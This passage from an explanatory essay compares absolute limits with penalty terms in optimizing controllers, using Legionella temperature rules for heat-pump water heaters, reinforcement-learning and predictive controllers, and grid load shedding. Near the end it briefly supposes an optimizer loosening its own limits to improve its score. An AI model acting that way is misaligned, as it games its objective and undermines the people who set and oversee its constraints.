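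The right limit also depends on who uses the water. A Swiss standard described in *Legionella in Hot Water Heat Pump (HWHP) Systems* rates single-family homes as low risk, apartment buildings with a central supply as medium risk, and hospitals as high risk. *Legionella and Biofilms* describes an eight-year hospital study in which keeping the water at 55°C or above substantially reduced how often staff detected *Legionella*.

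Building operators can save energy without relaxing the temperature limit. Knutsson and Wallin (2026), in *Optimizing energy efficiency and legionella control in hot water circulation systems*, built a full-scale copy of the hot-water loop in a 20-apartment building. Swedish rules require at least 50°C throughout such loops, so they kept the returning water at 50°C and compared two pumping speeds. Heat losses were nearly the same, but the slower speed cut the pump's electricity use from 946 to 280 kWh a year and total energy use by 12%.

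They also argue that the rules could allow cooler water combined with regular heat shocks. In their rig, 30 minutes at 65°C cut *Legionella* from about 2,000 to fewer than 10 per 100 milliliters, but the count was back to 870 within 14 days. Their modeling suggests that running at 48°C with a weekly shock would save 18% to 22%. They didn't report testing that schedule, and the experiment covered one type of *Legionella* for eight weeks. *Legionella Persistence in Manufactured Water Systems* describes buildings where some bacteria survived heat treatment or soon returned. If a building relies on heat shocks, the schedule has to be as strict as the temperature limit it replaces.

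For *Legionella*, the coldest part of a hot-water system matters most. Knutsson and Wallin found the bacteria in both sampled buildings with towel warmers on the hot-water loop, but in only 3 of the 26 without them. Water can stagnate and cool in a towel warmer, and a thermometer on the tank wouldn't show it.

### Controllers that put a price on hygiene

Some experimental controllers use penalties instead of an absolute limit. Heidari, Maréchal and Khovalyg (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for occupant-centric operation of residential energy system*, trained an agent to run a simulated heat pump, using hot-water records from three real houses. A model estimated the *Legionella* concentration every hour. The agent lost 10 points if the estimate exceeded 500,000 per liter, no matter by how much, and 12 points if it supplied water below 40°C. It therefore lost more points for supplying lukewarm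 water than for exceeding the *Legionella* limit.

Over four weeks, the agent used 29%, 40% and 76% less energy in the three houses than a controller with a 60°C setting. Solar power explains much of the largest saving, which came in July. The highest estimated concentration was about 50,000, a tenth of the limit. That is encouraging, but concentrations never came close enough to the limit to test whether the penalty would keep them below it, and they were modelled, not measured in water samples. *An occupant-centric control framework for balancing comfort, energy use and hygiene* (2022), a related study by the same team, reports a 23.8% saving with comfort and hygiene maintained.

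*Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a predictive controller in an occupied house, where it used 37% less energy than a constant 60°C setting. The controller incurred a penalty whenever the tank's average temperature fell below 48.8°C. At the local electricity price, the penalty was equivalent to about $1.24 per hour for each degree below that limit, while heating the whole tank by one degree cost about 0.7 cents. When the penalty is so much larger than the possible saving, a limit enforced by a penalty works almost like an absolute one, and even a much better optimizer would have little incentive to break it.

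However, the researchers switched the penalty off during and shortly after medium and large draws, because the controller overheated the tank during long showers to avoid falling below 48.8°C. A brief exemption makes sense for a hazard that develops over days. But they didn't limit the total time the penalty could be off, and the remaining safeguard, a minimum thermostat setting of 43.3°C, is within the range where *Legionella* grows.

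An absolute time limit would close this gap. An earlier controller by Heidari and colleagues had to heat the tank to 60°C at least once a day, which protects hygiene while letting the optimizer choose the cheapest hour. *Model Predictive Control Design for Unlocking the Energy Flexibility of Heat Pump* (2024) requires only that water for a dining hall and gym showers stay above 60°C "most of the time", which is too vague to enforce.

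### The case against absolute limits

Absolute limits can conflict. Water hot enough to suppress *Legionella* can also scald, so there might be no temperature that satisfies both a minimum and a maximum at the same tap. *Legionella in Primary School Hot Water Systems from Two Municipalities* found the bacteria in 97% to 100% of the hot-water systems in the Danish schools it investigated, but warns that hotter water could scald users. WaterSafe's *What temperature should hot water be stored at?* recommends mixing valves near taps where this is a risk. The valve cools the water just before someone uses it, so the minimum can apply in the tank and pipes and the maximum at the tap.

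A set of absolute limits can also be impossible to satisfy all at once, and the solver then returns no plan, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. To avoid this, Reyes Premer and colleagues left the heater's minimum setting out of their optimization and applied it to the solver's answer afterward.

Other limits waste capacity. A fixed line rating costs the two-plant city $750 an hour on a cool day. Knutsson and Wallin estimate that hot-water loops in Swedish apartment buildings lose 2.5 to 4.3 terawatt-hours of heat a year, so requiring an unnecessarily high temperature across the whole country is expensive.

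The most serious objection to an absolute limit is that it can protect one component while harming the wider system, as the generators' automatic disconnections did in Spain. Engineers can reduce this risk by setting each cut-off close to the level that would damage the equipment and allowing a short delay where the equipment can tolerate it.

These are good reasons to have few absolute limits and to choose them carefully, but weaker reasons to replace every absolute limit with a penalty, because a penalty doesn't create a safe action where none exists. If the optimizer can't meet every limit, the penalties determine which one it breaks, and designers may never have considered that choice when setting the penalties.

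### Priority orders and planned cuts

A lexicographic ordering settles that choice in advance. It ranks the limits by priority, with cost last, and the controller comes as close as it can to meeting each limit before moving to the next.

Suppose the city's local plant breaks down while demand is 150 MW. The line can carry 100 MW indefinitely or 115 MW for an hour. The operator might use this order:

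1. Keep the line within its emergency rating and time limit.
2. Supply hospitals and other essential services, which need 20 MW.
3. Supply everyone else.
4. Keep the line within its normal rating.
5. Minimize cost.

For the first hour, the line carries 115 MW and the operator cuts off 35 MW of ordinary demand. After that, the flow has to return to 100 MW, so the cut grows to 50 MW unless the plant is running again. If the operator tried to supply everyone, the line would fail and the whole city would lose power.

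Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Planning it in advance lets the operator decide who loses power and for how long. Weitzman points out that a shortage can do severe harm if some people go completely without, and less if everyone shares it. In the first hour, the 35 MW cut is about 27% of ordinary demand, so the operator could rotate it among neighborhoods, leaving each without power for about 16 minutes.

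When an absolute limit fixes the total, a price can still help determine who gets how much. For a fixed supply, Weitzman prefers giving people ration tickets they can resell, so that those who can most easily do without will sell theirs. PJM does something similar when it calls on customers who have agreed in advance to use less.

The order has to fit the type of emergency. Spain's automatic load shedding was designed for a shortage of generation, but during the blackout it raised a voltage that was already too high. Operators therefore need to make separate plans for different kinds of failure and test how each plan affects the other limits.

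### Who should be able to change a limit?

An optimizer should never be able to change its own limits, since loosening one may be the easiest way to improve its score. People can have the same incentive. Owners and customers will press hardest to relax the limits with the highest shadow prices.

Weitzman notes that the choice between prices and quantities may also determine who is in charge. If an agency sets prices and a legislature sets quantities, prices will be more flexible, but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests.

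In Texas, ERCOT runs the dispatch, but the state's utility commission must approve both the method for setting the penalty caps and the caps themselves. Within the approved method, ERCOT can lower the cap on a limit that dispatch can't meet. This lets it respond quickly without changing the rules on its own.

The same division could work for absolute limits. Engineers would estimate where damage begins, and a body that answers to the people at risk would decide how much margin to require. Operators could relax a limit in an emergency, but only within a range the body had approved, for a fixed time and with a record of the reason.

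Hot-water rules need this kind of oversight if they become more flexible. Knutsson and Wallin want building codes to accept proof that a system controls *Legionella* in place of a constant 50°C. Their conditions include a properly balanced system, documented heat shocks and temperature monitoring, and they warn that a badly run system could increase the risk. Because the landlord saves on heating, someone else should also check that these conditions are met.
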